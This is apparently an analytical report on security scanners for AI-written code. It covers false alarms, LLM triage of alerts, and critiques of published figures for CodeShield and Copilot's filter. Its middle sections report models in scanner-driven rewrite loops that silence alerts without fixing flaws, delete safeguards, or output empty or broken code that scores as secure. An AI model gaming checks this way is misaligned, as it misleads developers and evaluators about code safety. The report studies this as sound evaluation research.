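According to Sourcegraph's *Notes on code security at Google*, a new check must produce less than 10% effective false positives. Developers can mark a warning as "Not useful", and the team that wrote the check must improve or remove it if it proves unhelpful. The 10% is a share of warnings, so it is a very strict limit when vulnerabilities are rare. A filter that catches 34 vulnerabilities could raise at most three false alarms on the 9,900 sound outputs and stay within the limit, even if developers acted on every correct alert.

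This measure works because developers won't spend time on warnings that seem pointless. It would work badly for a coding agent that changes its code after every alert and sometimes breaks it.

The timing of a warning matters too. Google shows warnings during code review because developers are already prepared to make changes then. A filter that checks code as soon as a model writes it may have a similar advantage, since nobody has built on that code yet.

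### When missed flaws worry people more

Some organizations are more afraid of missing a flaw than of false alarms. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 paper by Ami and colleagues, who interviewed 20 practitioners. The 2024 paper's title begins "False negative - that one is going to kill you". That is nearly the opposite of "forget this", though one remark doesn't show how many of the 20 felt that way.

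The Chinese technology company Tencent accepts many false alarms because it would rather read them than miss bugs. Its own scanner, BkCheck, checks every commit in the advertising business that Du and colleagues studied. Developers read every alarm, and a second reviewer checks each one they judge to be false. At least 76% of the alarms are false, and the researchers think the real figure is above 90%. The two developers and three reviewers they interviewed said that people take the alarms seriously.

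Compulsory review can evidently keep people reading, but each reading takes about ten minutes. If the 1,094 alerts in the 1% example took as long, the first round would need 182 hours and the second, for the false alarms, another 177. That is more than ten hours of work for each of the 34 vulnerabilities. Some companies would gladly spend that time to prevent a serious breach, but a developer waiting for one function from a coding assistant probably wouldn't.

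### Blocking and warning

When a filter only warns, developers still have the code, so the filter stops a vulnerability only if they act on the warning. If the filter's recall is 34% and developers act on half of the correct warnings, it stops 17% of vulnerabilities. A new rule could raise recall to 40% but add so many false alarms that developers act on only 40% of the correct warnings. The filter would then stop 16% of vulnerabilities, slightly fewer than before, despite its higher recall.

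Developers can also silence a warning with a comment in the code. *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) cites a finding that 50.8% of such comments no longer silence anything because the code has changed. These leftover comments may later hide a real vulnerability.

A block works even if nobody reads the alert, but a false block takes away sound code. In the 1% example, the filter would withhold more than a tenth of all sound outputs to stop 34 vulnerable ones. Users can't check code they never received, so they may never learn that the block was a mistake and may assume the code was dangerous. Few people will complain about an error they can't see, so a "Not useful" button would miss most false blocks. To count them, a team has to keep a sample of the blocked code and have someone label it.

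Whether to block therefore depends on precision and on what each kind of error costs. If H is the harm that blocking a vulnerable output prevents and C is the cost of withholding a sound one, blocking is better than doing nothing when:

- H / C > (1 − precision) / precision

At a precision of 67%, blocking is worthwhile if letting a vulnerability through is at least half as harmful as a false block. At 3%, it has to be about 31 times as harmful. Precision differs between rules, so a team could block on its most precise rules and only warn on the rest.

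Tencent's process falls between the two. The scanner holds up a commit, but reviewers can clear it, so a false alarm takes them 10 to 20 minutes to review and the code is kept. A filter inside a coding assistant usually has no such reviewer. It can send the code back to the model for rewriting instead of refusing the request, but the model may then change code that had nothing wrong with it.

### Why CodeQL raises false alarms

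Reducing false alarms requires knowing what causes them. Sajadi, Dutta and Chatterjee (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements for Java*, ran CodeQL on code with 167 known vulnerabilities from 110 Java projects. The ten rules with the most false alarms raised 19,456 of them, and found seven of the 81 known vulnerabilities that those rules should have covered. The researchers took 50 false alarms from each rule and worked out why each one was wrong:

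| Cause | Share of the 500 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL missed a check or limit that makes the code safe | 37% | A web request names a dataset to delete, but the program first checks that the dataset is registered |
| Attackers can't reach the code in normal use | 29% | An offline evaluation tool builds a SQL query from joined strings |
| Only trusted people control the value or see the output | 28% | A file name comes from a web request that only an administrator can send |
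| CodeQL lost track of a lock | 5% | A program always releases the lock in a cleanup step |
| The final operation is harmless | 1% | A program writes data to an internal stream that CodeQL treats as a web page |

The second and third causes make up 57% of the sample. In many of these cases CodeQL traced the data correctly, and the alarm was false only because no attacker could exploit the code. For example, the joined string in the evaluation tool is a weakness but not a vulnerability. More precise data-flow analysis wouldn't remove these alarms, because it would still lack information about who runs the program and where.

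These percentages don't describe all of CodeQL's false alarms, because the researchers sampled the same number from each rule. Two rules about log files raised 14,600 of the 19,456 false alarms, or 75%. Neither rule found a known vulnerability, although the test contained only three for them to find. Turning both off would have removed these false alarms without reducing the number of known vulnerabilities found, but it would have left the projects without a check for passwords and other secrets in their logs.

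### Adding exceptions to the rules

Sajadi and colleagues then wrote exceptions for the causes they had found. One exception ignores test code, and another accepts a lock if the program releases it in a cleanup block. Together, the exceptions removed 409 of the 500 false alarms the researchers had studied (82%), but only 15.8% of the reports in the full dataset. Many exceptions fit only one project. One, for example, names a specific class and method that few other programs will contain.

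The exceptions also removed seven of CodeQL's 56 correct reports, or 12.5%. On the full dataset, they removed correct reports at nearly the same rate as false ones, so precision stayed at about 0.3%. The 12.5% is very uncertain because the 56 reports concerned only seven vulnerabilities. Even so, the 82% figure greatly overstates what the exceptions would do for a new project.

Coding agents could adapt some of the exceptions. With the researchers' versions as templates, OpenAI's Codex removed a chosen false alarm in 28 of 50 tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Code in 31. Without templates, each succeeded in 14. A task counted as a success if the edited rule compiled and no longer raised the chosen alarm, so these rates don't measure how many real vulnerabilities the edited rules would miss.

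### Having a model sort the alerts

A team can also keep the rules unchanged and have a language model dismiss the alerts it classifies as false. Du and colleagues tested this on 433 of Tencent's alerts, mostly about C and C++ code. Of these, 328 were false and 105 were real bugs, such as reading outside an array or dividing by zero.

Simply asking a model for a verdict worked badly. Claude Opus 4 dismissed only 26% of the false alarms, along with 17% of the real bugs. The best method, LLM4PFA, begins with static analysis, which collects the conditions that must hold for the program to reach the reported bug. A model then works out whether they can all hold at once. If they can't, the bug can never occur and the alarm is false. The results depended on the model:

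| Model used with LLM4PFA | False alarms removed | Real bugs lost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 94% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 14% |
| Qwen-3-Coder | 98% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 25% |

All four removed nearly all the false alarms, but none kept the 90% of real bugs that companies expect. Du and colleagues therefore suggest that the model could replace one of Tencent's two rounds of review, with people still doing the other. The check takes about a minute or less and costs at most 12 cents per alarm. The model's explanation cuts the time a person needs to judge an alarm from about ten minutes to three.

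A tool that sorts real alarms from false ones can have high accuracy and still discard real bugs. LineVul, an older detector in the same test, dismissed every alarm, including all 105 real bugs. Its accuracy was 76% because 76% of the alarms were false.

If a sorter with Claude Opus 4's rates checked CodeQL's alerts in the 1% example, false alarms would fall from 1,060 to about 64 and catches from 34 to 30, raising precision from 3% to 32%. That seems worthwhile if people would otherwise ignore the alerts. However, 70 of the 100 vulnerabilities would be missed instead of 66, and the sorter's rates may be quite different for Python vulnerabilities.

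The study's results also depend on Tencent's reviewers having judged the alarms correctly. If a tired reviewer dismissed a real bug and the second reviewer agreed, the researchers would have marked a model correct for making the same mistake. Alert fatigue, which is a reason to have a model sort the alarms, can therefore also inflate that model's score.

A good result on a benchmark may not carry over to real projects. In *ZeroFalse*, Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2025) had ten models sort CodeQL alerts into real vulnerabilities and false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an F1 score of 91% on the OWASP Benchmark but only 37% on alerts from seven real projects. GPT-5 did best on the real projects, with a recall of 91%, so it missed about 9% of the real vulnerabilities that CodeQL had reported.

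### Agents that investigate alerts

A coding agent can open other files before it judges an alert. Xiong and Zhang compared three agent systems, Aider, OpenHands and SWE-agent, each running on three models. Their main test used the OWASP Benchmark, where at least one of four scanners had flagged 98.3% of the programs without vulnerabilities. SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 reduced that share to 6.3%, but it also dismissed the alerts on 314 of the 1,411 vulnerable programs it judged (22%).

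The agent dismissed about 1% of the SQL injection flaws and 2% of the command injection flaws, but 77% of the weak encryption flaws and 85% of the weak hashing flaws. Xiong and Zhang suggest that it may have treated many cryptography alerts as advice about good practice rather than reports of exploitable flaws. A team could let such an agent dismiss injection alerts and have a person read the cryptography alerts.

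About half of the programs in the OWASP Benchmark are vulnerable, so at the same detection and false alarm rates, precision would be lower where vulnerabilities are rarer. If 1% of 10,000 outputs were vulnerable, the scanners and agent together would catch 78 of the 100 vulnerabilities and raise about 620 false alarms, a precision of 11%.

In their abstract, Xiong and Zhang report that agents identified up to 93.3% of the false alarms from real Java projects. That figure belongs to OpenHands with GPT-5, which also dismissed two thirds of the real vulnerabilities. The test used 50 CodeQL alerts, and the published percentages correspond to these counts, leaving out two unfinished runs with GPT-5:

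| Model used with OpenHands | False alarms removed | Real vulnerabilities lost |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 12 of 31 (39%) | 0 of 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21 of 31 (68%) | 2 of 19 (11%) |
| GPT-5 | 28 of 30 (93%) | 12 of 18 (67%) |

With so few alerts, the exact percentages don't mean much. But an agent that dismisses most alerts will remove most false alarms even if its judgment is poor, so the share of false alarms removed is nearly useless without the share of real vulnerabilities dismissed along with them.

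The agents did best on 50 alerts about C and C++ code that was newer than the model's training data. SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 dismissed 21 of the 22 false alarms and only one of the 28 correct alerts. When it could not open other files, its accuracy fell from 96% to 44%. However, at least 12 of the 22 false alarms were claims that the program never used a certain variable. The agent could disprove those by searching for the variable's name, which is much easier than deciding whether an attacker can exploit a flaw.

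More investigation can also increase false alarms. DeepSeek Chat wrongly kept alerts on 11.2% of the sound OWASP programs when working alone and 13.1% when working through SWE-agent. In 145 cases, it was right alone but wrong as an agent. As an agent, it tended to drift from the alert it was supposed to check to other possible problems, such as a missing cookie setting, and call the program vulnerable because of them.

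### When the model trusts the scanner

A model that works with a scanner has to distinguish the scanner's true claims from its false ones. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave models functions from PrimeVul with notes like those a static analysis tool might produce, some of them deliberately false. The false notes described a missing safety check as present in vulnerable functions, and an existing check as missing in repaired ones.

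False assurances misled many of the models. One DeepSeek model found 75% of the vulnerable functions when given true notes and 64% when given false assurances. Four of seven models tested later lost 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly lower any model's accuracy. They raised the first DeepSeek model's accuracy on repaired functions from 67% to 79%, apparently because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it.

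The DeepSeek model could usually identify a false assurance when asked to check it, but it often didn't check in its ordinary reviews. In those reviews, it disputed at least 28% of the false assurances and 80% of the false alarms. When Liu and Gao asked it to verify each claim separately, it rejected 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms.

This result only partly supports using the model to sort alerts. The model does check alarms, but in the separate verification it also rejected 45% of the true concerns. Not every true concern is a vulnerability, since a function may rely on its caller to check a value, but a sorter that rejects so many would probably dismiss some real vulnerabilities.

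The risk is greater when a scanner's notes label something as safe. Iranmanesh and colleagues, for instance, give their models notes on whether the program cleans the input before it reaches a dangerous operation. If a note wrongly indicates that the input is cleaned, the model may not check the flawed code closely.

Telling the model to be careful did not reliably help. When Liu and Gao presented the assurances as claims to verify, detection rose from 64% to 82% on the functions they had used to choose that wording. On new functions, detection rose only from 38% to 45%, and the increase was not statistically significant.

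Checking the notes in a separate step worked better. One call to the model checked the notes against the code, and a second reviewed the function with the rejected notes marked as contradicted. On new functions with false assurances, the DeepSeek model's detection rate rose from 54% to 66%. It found 23 vulnerabilities it had missed without the extra step, but missed six it had found before. A model from Alibaba improved from 78% to 84%, which could be chance, and it found slightly fewer vulnerabilities when the notes were true. The extra step doubles the number of model calls, which matters less on a pull request than when a user is waiting for an answer.

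## What happens when a filter is graded by its own detector

Rerunning the filter's own scanner is the easiest way to test code that the filter has sent back for rewriting, but a low alert count doesn't show that the final program is safer. The model rewrote the program to get rid of that scanner's alerts, so we would expect a low count whether or not the code improved.

### The rewrite loop

The loop has four steps:

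1. The model writes a program.
2. The scanner checks it and raises an alert, for instance about the joined string in `find_items`.
3. The model receives the alert and rewrites the program.
4. The scanner checks the new version. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the alerts stop or the loop reaches its limit of rounds.

The alert about `find_items` could disappear because the model switched to a parameterized query, which repairs the flaw. It could also disappear because the model built the same unsafe query in a form that the rule doesn't match, or deleted the query. The scanner reports no alerts in any of these cases, so an evaluator can't distinguish them by the alert count.

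Suppose 100 of a model's programs are vulnerable, the scanner flags 60 of them, and the loop runs until no alerts remain. The scanner's count of vulnerable programs falls from 60 to zero, but the loop doesn't change the 40 that the scanner missed. If the model properly repaired only half of the 60 flagged programs, 70 vulnerable programs remain, and the scanner's recall on them is 0%. Any scanner would have 0% recall on the vulnerable programs left by its own completed loop, because the loop runs until the scanner flags nothing.

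### Gains that the independent oracle didn't confirm

Lunghi and colleagues measured how far the scanner's count can differ from an independent judgment. They gave scanner alerts to DeepSeek-V4.1-flash and the two Qwen2.5 models in four main ways:

- **FDSP**, a method from earlier research, has the model put Bandit's report into words, propose several fixes and try each one until Bandit reports nothing.
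- **FDSP with Semgrep** does the same with a different scanner.
- **Comment** runs Semgrep after each line while the model is still writing. After an alert, it deletes the recent code and inserts a comment that names the issue to avoid.
- **Steering** also deletes the flagged code, but adds the alert and a recommended fix to the user's message. It tells the model to ignore the recommendation if it conflicts with the task.

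For comparison, the models also wrote programs with no guidance, and with Self-Refine, in which a model criticizes and revises its own code without a scanner.

The researchers scored the final programs in two ways. One score was the share of tasks for which the program worked and neither Bandit nor Semgrep flagged it. The other was the share for which it worked and the benchmark's own oracle found it secure. On RiskyPy, where the oracle is a model judge, the scores changed by the following number of percentage points compared with no guidance. The first number in each cell is for working, alert-free programs and the second is for working, secure ones:

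| Strategy | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Qwen2.5-72B | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDSP | +27.4 / −4.1 | +27.9 / −4.1 | +43.8 / +13.7 |
| FDSP with Semgrep | +28.8 / −4.1 | +29.7 / −4.6 | +48.4 / +9.1 |
| Comment | +24.7 / 0.0 | +28.8 / +0.5 | +12.3 / −6.8 |
| Steering | +21.9 / −2.7 | +25.1 / −4.1 | +47.0 / +11.9 |

All 12 gains in alert-free programs were statistically significant, but only two of the gains in secure programs were, those from FDSP and Steering on DeepSeek. The share of working, secure programs fell in seven of the 12 comparisons, although none of these drops was significant.

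RiskyPy is small and its judge makes mistakes, so the study could have missed a real security gain of a few points, but probably not one as large as most of the gains in the alert-free score.

False alarms explain part of the difference. Removing an alert from a secure program raises the score the scanner gives without making the program safer. For Qwen2.5-72B without guidance, 19.2% of programs worked and had no alerts, while 34.7% worked and were secure. With Steering, the figures were 44.3% and 30.6%. The alert-free score went from understating the share of working, secure programs to overstating it. A tester therefore can't use a scanner's errors on ordinary model output to correct its count after a rewrite loop.

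### What happened to each alert

Lunghi and colleagues also traced what happened after each Semgrep rule interrupted a program during Steering. They assigned each case to the first of these categories that applied:

- **Did nothing:** the rule still flagged the final program, or the program written without guidance was already secure.
- **Broke:** the guided program didn't work, but the unguided one did.
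- **Already broken:** the unguided program didn't work.
- **Silenced:** the alert disappeared and the program worked, but it was still insecure.
- **Solved:** the alert disappeared, and the program worked and was secure.

Across the three benchmarks, the cases divided as follows:

| Model | Did nothing | Broke | Already broken | Silenced | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 60 | 24 | 12 | 9 | 1 |
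| Qwen2.5-72B | 204 | 51 | 30 | 20 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 220 | 32 | 10 | 28 | 64 |

If success is measured by counting alerts, "silenced" and "solved" cases both count as successes. DeepSeek's total would then combine 64 solved cases with 28 silenced ones. Qwen2.5-72B had more silenced cases than solved ones.

In a silenced case, the program is still insecure but Semgrep no longer flags it. The oracle evaluates the whole program, so a case counts as silenced whether the model hid the flaw that Semgrep flagged or repaired it and left a different one in place. The number of silenced cases is therefore an upper limit on hidden flaws, and the number of solved cases is a lower limit on repairs.

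The results depended partly on how much code the model had to change. To satisfy one rule, the model has to use a safer XML parser, which is usually a simple substitution. Steering solved 30 of DeepSeek's 99 cases under this rule and broke two. Replacing `eval` is harder because the model has to write new code that does the same job. Steering solved 21 of DeepSeek's 33 `eval` cases and broke none, but it solved only two of Qwen2.5-72B's 63 and broke 23.

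### Safeguards that disappear without an alert

Rewriting can also weaken code that the scanner never flagged. In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-Nano revise 24 programs over ten rounds, with requests such as adding features or improving speed. In one version of the test, Semgrep checked the code after each round, and the system rejected changes that introduced vulnerabilities by Semgrep's count.

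Semgrep found no program with more serious vulnerabilities at the end than at the start. But a separate reviewer, Claude Opus 4.5, found that security problems increased in 20.8% of the runs with Semgrep checking and 12.5% of the runs without it. In one case, a user asked for simpler code and the model deleted a function that validated input. The program still used a parameterized query, so Semgrep had nothing to flag.

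The researchers suggest that passing the scan may have encouraged the model to make larger, riskier changes. The evidence for this is weak, because the percentages are 20 and 12 of 96 runs, a difference that could easily be chance. The reviewer also counted safeguards whose loss may not have made the program exploitable. The deleted function, for example, was a second line of defense behind the parameterized query. Still, the reviewer's findings are a good reason not to treat Semgrep's zero as proof that security had stayed the same.

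### When the warning contradicts the task

On BaxBench, Steering often made models break working programs by removing a network setting that the tasks require but a Semgrep rule warns against. The models removed the setting in 79 of the 83 cases where the rule had raised an alert and the unguided program worked, even though their instructions gave the task priority.

These models usually changed the code in response to the false alarm, whereas a developer could ignore it and leave the code intact. The models didn't act on every warning, however. Many RiskyPy tasks involve fetching a user-supplied web address, which another Semgrep rule flags, and DeepSeek kept the flagged behavior in 53% of those cases.

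DeepSeek's results on BaxBench show how misleading a security score can be when the program doesn't work. All percentages are shares of the full set of tasks:

| Guidance | Flagged by Semgrep | Successfully attacked | Working | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1% | 32.1% | 65.9% | 38.9% |
| Steering | 3.6% | 22.2% | 48.0% | 28.6% |
| FDSP with Semgrep | 0.0% | 22.2% | 44.0% | 24.6% |
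| FDSP | 2.8% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 2.4% |

All three kinds of guidance reduced alerts and successful attacks, but they also left fewer applications that were both working and secure. FDSP had the best possible result against attacks only because almost none of its applications worked.

### Broken and empty code that counts as secure

Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, give an extreme example. They asked DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite for a function that creates files containing random numbers. The function worked, but it used unchecked external input in file paths, so someone could make it write outside the intended directory. They then applied CodeGuard+, a method that steers a model toward secure code as it writes. The new version contained only the import statements and the function's opening line, which a test that measured only security would count as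 a success.

The researchers looked for the same problem in CodeGuard+ and three other methods, SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec. They found 183 cases across the four methods in which a working but insecure program became one that passed the scanners but no longer worked. They read the code and found that in 143 of the 183 cases (78%), the new program lacked the vulnerable part.

PromSec shows how grading a filter with its own detector can affect the score. It keeps revising the user's prompt until a scanner, Bandit, finds no vulnerabilities in the resulting code. With GPT-3.5-Turbo on one benchmark, PromSec raised the share of programs that Bandit classified as secure from 75% to 85%. But the share that passed all the functional tests fell from 51% to 32%, and the share that both passed those tests and had no alerts from any of three scanners fell from 32% to 24%.

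Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, rescored SafeCoder, SVEN and PromSec by a stricter standard. SafeCoder trains a model on examples of secure code, and its developers had used CodeQL to measure security. CodeQL classified 64.8% of SafeCoder's expected outputs as secure, and Bandit classified 54.6% as secure. Reportedly, only 10.2% met the consensus standard for secure and working code, which required passing both scanners, a GPT-4o judge and a set of unit tests. At least 37% of the outputs didn't work.

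The exact size of the drop is uncertain. The paper attributes the 54.6% to CodeQL in its discussion but to Bandit in its detailed results. The consensus figure is also inconsistent with the other results. It exceeds 3.0%, the share of SafeCoder's outputs that passed the unit tests, even though a program must pass those tests to satisfy every check. But the tests come from CodeSecEval, which can fail safe code, so 3.0% may be too low. The consensus figure and the 3.0% are both still far below what either scanner reported.

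Some researchers still measure security and function on different programs. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation*, adjusted a small part of a model's parameters to make its code safer. Their main security score was the share of programs that CodeQL passed, after they removed duplicates and programs that didn't compile. They used a separate set of tasks to test whether the model could still write working code.

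Removing code that doesn't compile prevents it from counting as secure, but also hides how often the model fails. Suppose a model writes 25 different programs, ten don't compile, and CodeQL passes 12 of the other 15. The security score is 80%, although only 48% of the 25 programs compiled and passed CodeQL. An empty function that compiles would still count as secure. The researchers also ran a test that scored both properties on the same programs, and report that their method improved that result too.

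### Scoring security and function together

Secure-Pass@1 is a joint score for which the model gets one attempt at each task, and the program must pass every functional test and contain no detected vulnerability.

Dai and colleagues consider this too strict, since a program that fails one test may need only a small correction. They propose a score called SAFE, which gives partial credit:

- SAFE = s × (eᶜ − 1) / (e − 1)

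Here s is 1 if the tester finds no vulnerability and 0 otherwise, c is the share of functional tests the program passes, and e is the constant, about 2.718. An empty function that passes no functional tests scores 0. A program with no detected vulnerability scores 0.38 if it passes half the tests and 1 if it passes them all.

Partial credit can also reward a program for leaving out the dangerous part of a task. A program that passes only 80% of its tests because it omits the one risky feature scores 0.71 on SAFE and 0 on Secure-Pass@1. The developer would still have to write that feature, so Secure-Pass@1, the stricter measure, seems better for testing a filter.

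The score should also be a share of all tasks, including those where the program failed. Without guidance, about 59% of DeepSeek's working applications on BaxBench were secure, compared with 60% under Steering. These percentages don't reflect that Steering reduced the number of working applications by more than a quarter. With FDSP, all the working applications were secure, but each run produced only about two.

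Joint scoring removes the credit for broken code, but it doesn't make the security check more accurate. Dai and colleagues used scanners for the security half of the score. Of the 21 vulnerable programs in a sample they checked manually, CodeQL had caught two, Bandit three, and Bearer nine. A working program with a vulnerability that all three scanners miss would still get full marks.

### When a scanner's feedback and its count are useful

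Scanner feedback can make code safer even though the scanner is a poor way to measure the result. With DeepSeek on RiskyPy, Steering raised the share of working, secure programs from 52.5% to 64.4%, and FDSP raised it to 66.2%. But Self-Refine reached 63.5% without a scanner, so much of the improvement may have come from letting the model revise its code.

Steering's clearest advantage was that it generated only 1.7 times as much text as unguided DeepSeek, compared with 9.8 times for FDSP and 18.3 times for Self-Refine. None of the strategies significantly improved the joint score of either Qwen model.

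Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, found a similar pattern with newer models. One experiment used a loop that sent findings from Bandit and two other tools back to the model. With Claude Opus 5.5, the share of programs with at least one reported security issue fell from 43% to 14% on one set of tasks. On BaxBench, the share of applications that were both working and secure rose only from 58.5% to 61.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

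Three weaker models improved by 4 to 6 percentage points on BaxBench, and the gain was statistically significant for two of them. But the loop worked about as well as having the model write four programs and choosing the best one with the visible tests and the same tools. The scanner therefore had some value for choosing between drafts, even when sending its alerts back to the model added nothing further.

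Counting alerts also takes little work, since nobody has to write an attack or label a program, and it gives the same result each time. A team can use the count to notice that a new version of a model builds more queries by joining strings, or to check that a rewrite loop stops when it should. The count is more informative if nobody has used the scanner to train the model, choose between its drafts or send code back for rewriting.

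A second scanner helps only if it is independent of the first. On RiskyPy, the alert counts from Bandit and Semgrep moved together because the two share rules for the most common patterns. In Kadam's test, the program that counted the final issues also used reports from the tools that drove the loop.

Even a separate detector can exaggerate the benefit. Kadam compared 29 published security techniques with simply generating several programs and choosing the best. On a benchmark that counts alerts from a rule-based detector, 23 of the techniques had fewer alerts than this baseline. Only six scored higher on CWEval, which measures function and security together, and many of the differences there were small enough to be due to chance.

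## Why published efficacy figures may not hold in the field

Meta's CodeShield is one of the few output filters with published figures for both false alarms and missed vulnerabilities. It had a precision of 96% and a recall of 79%. People labeled the test code by hand, so the figures don't rely on the scanner to judge its own alerts. But the scanner still influenced the result, because Meta used it to choose the tests.

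### How Meta arrived at 96% and 79%

The figures are older than CodeShield. Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2023), in *Purple Llama CYBERSECEVAL*, introduced the scanner that CodeShield now runs, the Insecure Code Detector. It had about 189 rules for 50 CWE entries in eight programming languages. Meta built it for its CyberSecEval benchmark and used it at two stages:

1. The researchers ran the detector on open-source code and kept the places where a rule fired.
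2. They turned each place into a prompt. Some prompts contained the ten lines before the flagged code, and others described the code in English.
3. A model responded to the prompt, and the detector checked the response.

To measure the detector's accuracy, the researchers labeled 50 responses in each language as secure or insecure and compared their labels with the detector's.

Every prompt therefore began with a mistake that the detector had a rule for. If the model repeated the mistake, the detector had a good chance of catching it. Flaws that no rule covers could enter the test only by accident, so the 79% is closer to applicable recall than to ordinary recall. If no rule covered half the flaws in a team's code, recall on that code would be about 40%, even if the rules worked as well as they did for Meta. Using scanners to choose tasks probably raised recall on RiskyPy in a similar way.

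The detector also flags insecure practices rather than vulnerabilities. One example in the paper is a call to `strcpy`, a C function that copies text without checking that it fits in the available space. A reviewer can reasonably label the call insecure wherever it occurs, but an attacker can exploit it only by supplying text that is too long. The 96% therefore doesn't mean that attackers could exploit 96% of the flagged code.

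### Reconstructing the test

Bhatt and colleagues don't report how many of the labeled responses were insecure, how many people labeled each one, or whether those people knew the detector's verdict. A later Meta paper offers a clue about the first of these. Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024), in *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, credit CodeShield with an "accuracy of 90%", without explaining where the number comes from. If it comes from the same test, and the test had 400 responses (50 in each of eight languages), these counts fit all three figures:

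| | Insecure | Secure |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 130 | 5 |
| Not flagged | 35 | 230 |

Precision is then 130 / 135, recall is 130 / 165, and accuracy is 360 / 400. Other counts would fit too, but they would have to be similar unless the 90% figure came from a different test.

With 165 insecure responses, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 72% to 84%, so chance isn't a serious problem for the overall figure. Recall for any one language is much less certain, because each language would have only about 21 insecure responses. At that sample size, an observed recall of 79% would have an interval from about 58% to 91%.

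The share of insecure code, about 41% in this reconstruction, matters more. Suppose CodeShield kept the same recall and false positive rate (5 of 235, or 2.1%) on 10,000 outputs, of which 100 (1%) were insecure. It would catch 79 of the 100 insecure outputs and raise about 211 false alarms, so its precision would be 27%.

Production traffic appears to be very different from the benchmark. In CyberSecEval, the detector flagged about 30% of responses, averaged over the models tested. Meta reports that CodeShield's first tier passes about 90% or more of production traffic, so the filter flags at most about 10%. Some production traffic may contain little code, but precision measured on the benchmark's prompts is still a poor guide to precision in production.

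On these prompts, Meta's reviewers agreed with nearly all of the detector's flags, and the detector missed about a fifth of the code they considered insecure. That is a good result for a fast scanner that can handle incomplete code. Bhatt and colleagues claim only that the detector is accurate enough to measure a model's overall tendency to write insecure code across hundreds of tests.

### One test, several papers

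In 2024, Wan and colleagues repeated the 96% and 79% figures, but now as evidence of how well CodeShield works as a safeguard. Their description of the 50 labeled responses per language is almost unchanged, though they list seven languages instead of eight. They tested newer models, including Llama 3, but describe no new check of the detector on those models' code.

The 2025 LlamaFirewall paper by Chennabasappa and colleagues repeats the figures. According to an online summary of the paper, CodeShield has 96% precision and 79% recall across seven languages in CyberSecEval 3. These numbers appear to come from a single test in 2023, though a reader who finds them in papers from 2023, 2024 and 2025 could easily assume that Meta had measured them three times.

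Other researchers then cited the figures to justify using the detector as an oracle. *aiXamine* (2025), which describes a service for testing language models, uses CodeShield to judge whether code is secure because of its reported accuracy of about 90%. *Give LLMs a Security Course* (2025) uses the same detector to calculate the share of a model's programs that are secure, and cites the 96% precision.

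Precision is the wrong figure for judging how reliable the score is. The score counts a program as secure if the detector doesn't flag it, so missed flaws make the score too high, and precision doesn't measure them. In the reconstructed test, 35 of the 265 responses that passed (13%) were insecure. *Give LLMs a Security Course* also describes the detector as finding "vulnerable code", although Bhatt and colleagues had measured how well it finds insecure practices.

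### GitHub's filter and a rival's demonstrations

When GitHub added a filter to Copilot's suggestions in February 2023, it said the filter blocks insecure patterns in real time and targets the most common ones, "including hardcoded credentials, SQL injections, and path injections". In a path injection, an attacker supplies a file name that leads outside the intended directory. The announcement didn't include the filter's recall or false positive rate.

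The text named three patterns, but its heading was "Filtering out security vulnerabilities with a new AI system". Two days later, *GitHub Copilot Update* (Bartolo, 2023), a post on a Microsoft blog, used similar wording in a headline. People who read only the headings would reasonably expect the filter to catch more than a few common patterns.

In November 2023, Codeium, which had a competing coding assistant, tested the three patterns GitHub had named. Its post, *GitHub Copilot’s Security Filters Don’t Work* (2023), now appears under Cognition's name and includes a video for each pattern. In the first two, Copilot suggested code vulnerable to SQL injection and path injection, respectively. In the third, the testers put a secret key in one open file, and Copilot copied it into another.

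These demonstrations show that the filter missed simple examples of the patterns it was supposed to target, but not how often it missed them. A competitor chose the examples, and the post doesn't include the number of attempts it took to produce them. Even if the three had been a random sample, a filter with 63% recall would miss three flaws in a row about 5% of the time (0.37³), so the result doesn't rule out a fairly good filter.

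More demonstrations of this kind wouldn't let outsiders measure the recall of GitHub's filter. The filter replaces the suggestions it blocks, so any vulnerable suggestion a user sees is one it missed. Outsiders can count these misses but not the catches, and they need both to calculate recall. Codeium acknowledged that GitHub hadn't claimed to catch everything, and that Codeium's own product didn't do "a whole lot better".

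### Fewer vulnerable suggestions, for several possible reasons

Outsiders can't see what the filter catches, but they can check whether Copilot's suggestions became safer. In a study published in 2022, Pearce and colleagues tested an early version of Copilot on prompts that make security mistakes likely. Majdinasab, Bishop and colleagues repeated the Python part with a version released after the filter, in *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot's Generated Code* (2023). The share of vulnerable suggestions fell from 36.54% to 27.25%.

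Their results for each prompt add up as follows. The first three rows are the patterns that GitHub named:

| Kind of weakness | Vulnerable in the original study | Vulnerable in the replication |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded credentials (CWE-798) | 13 of 66 (20%) | 0 of 47 (0%) |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 33 of 57 (58%) | 23 of 52 (44%) |
| Path injection (CWE-22) | 12 of 30 (40%) | 3 of 25 (12%) |
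| Poorly protected credentials (CWE-522) | 40 of 61 (66%) | 3 of 46 (7%) |
| Loading untrusted data unsafely (CWE-502) | 20 of 68 (29%) | 35 of 57 (61%) |
| All 12 kinds tested | 209 of 572 (37%) | 112 of 411 (27%) |

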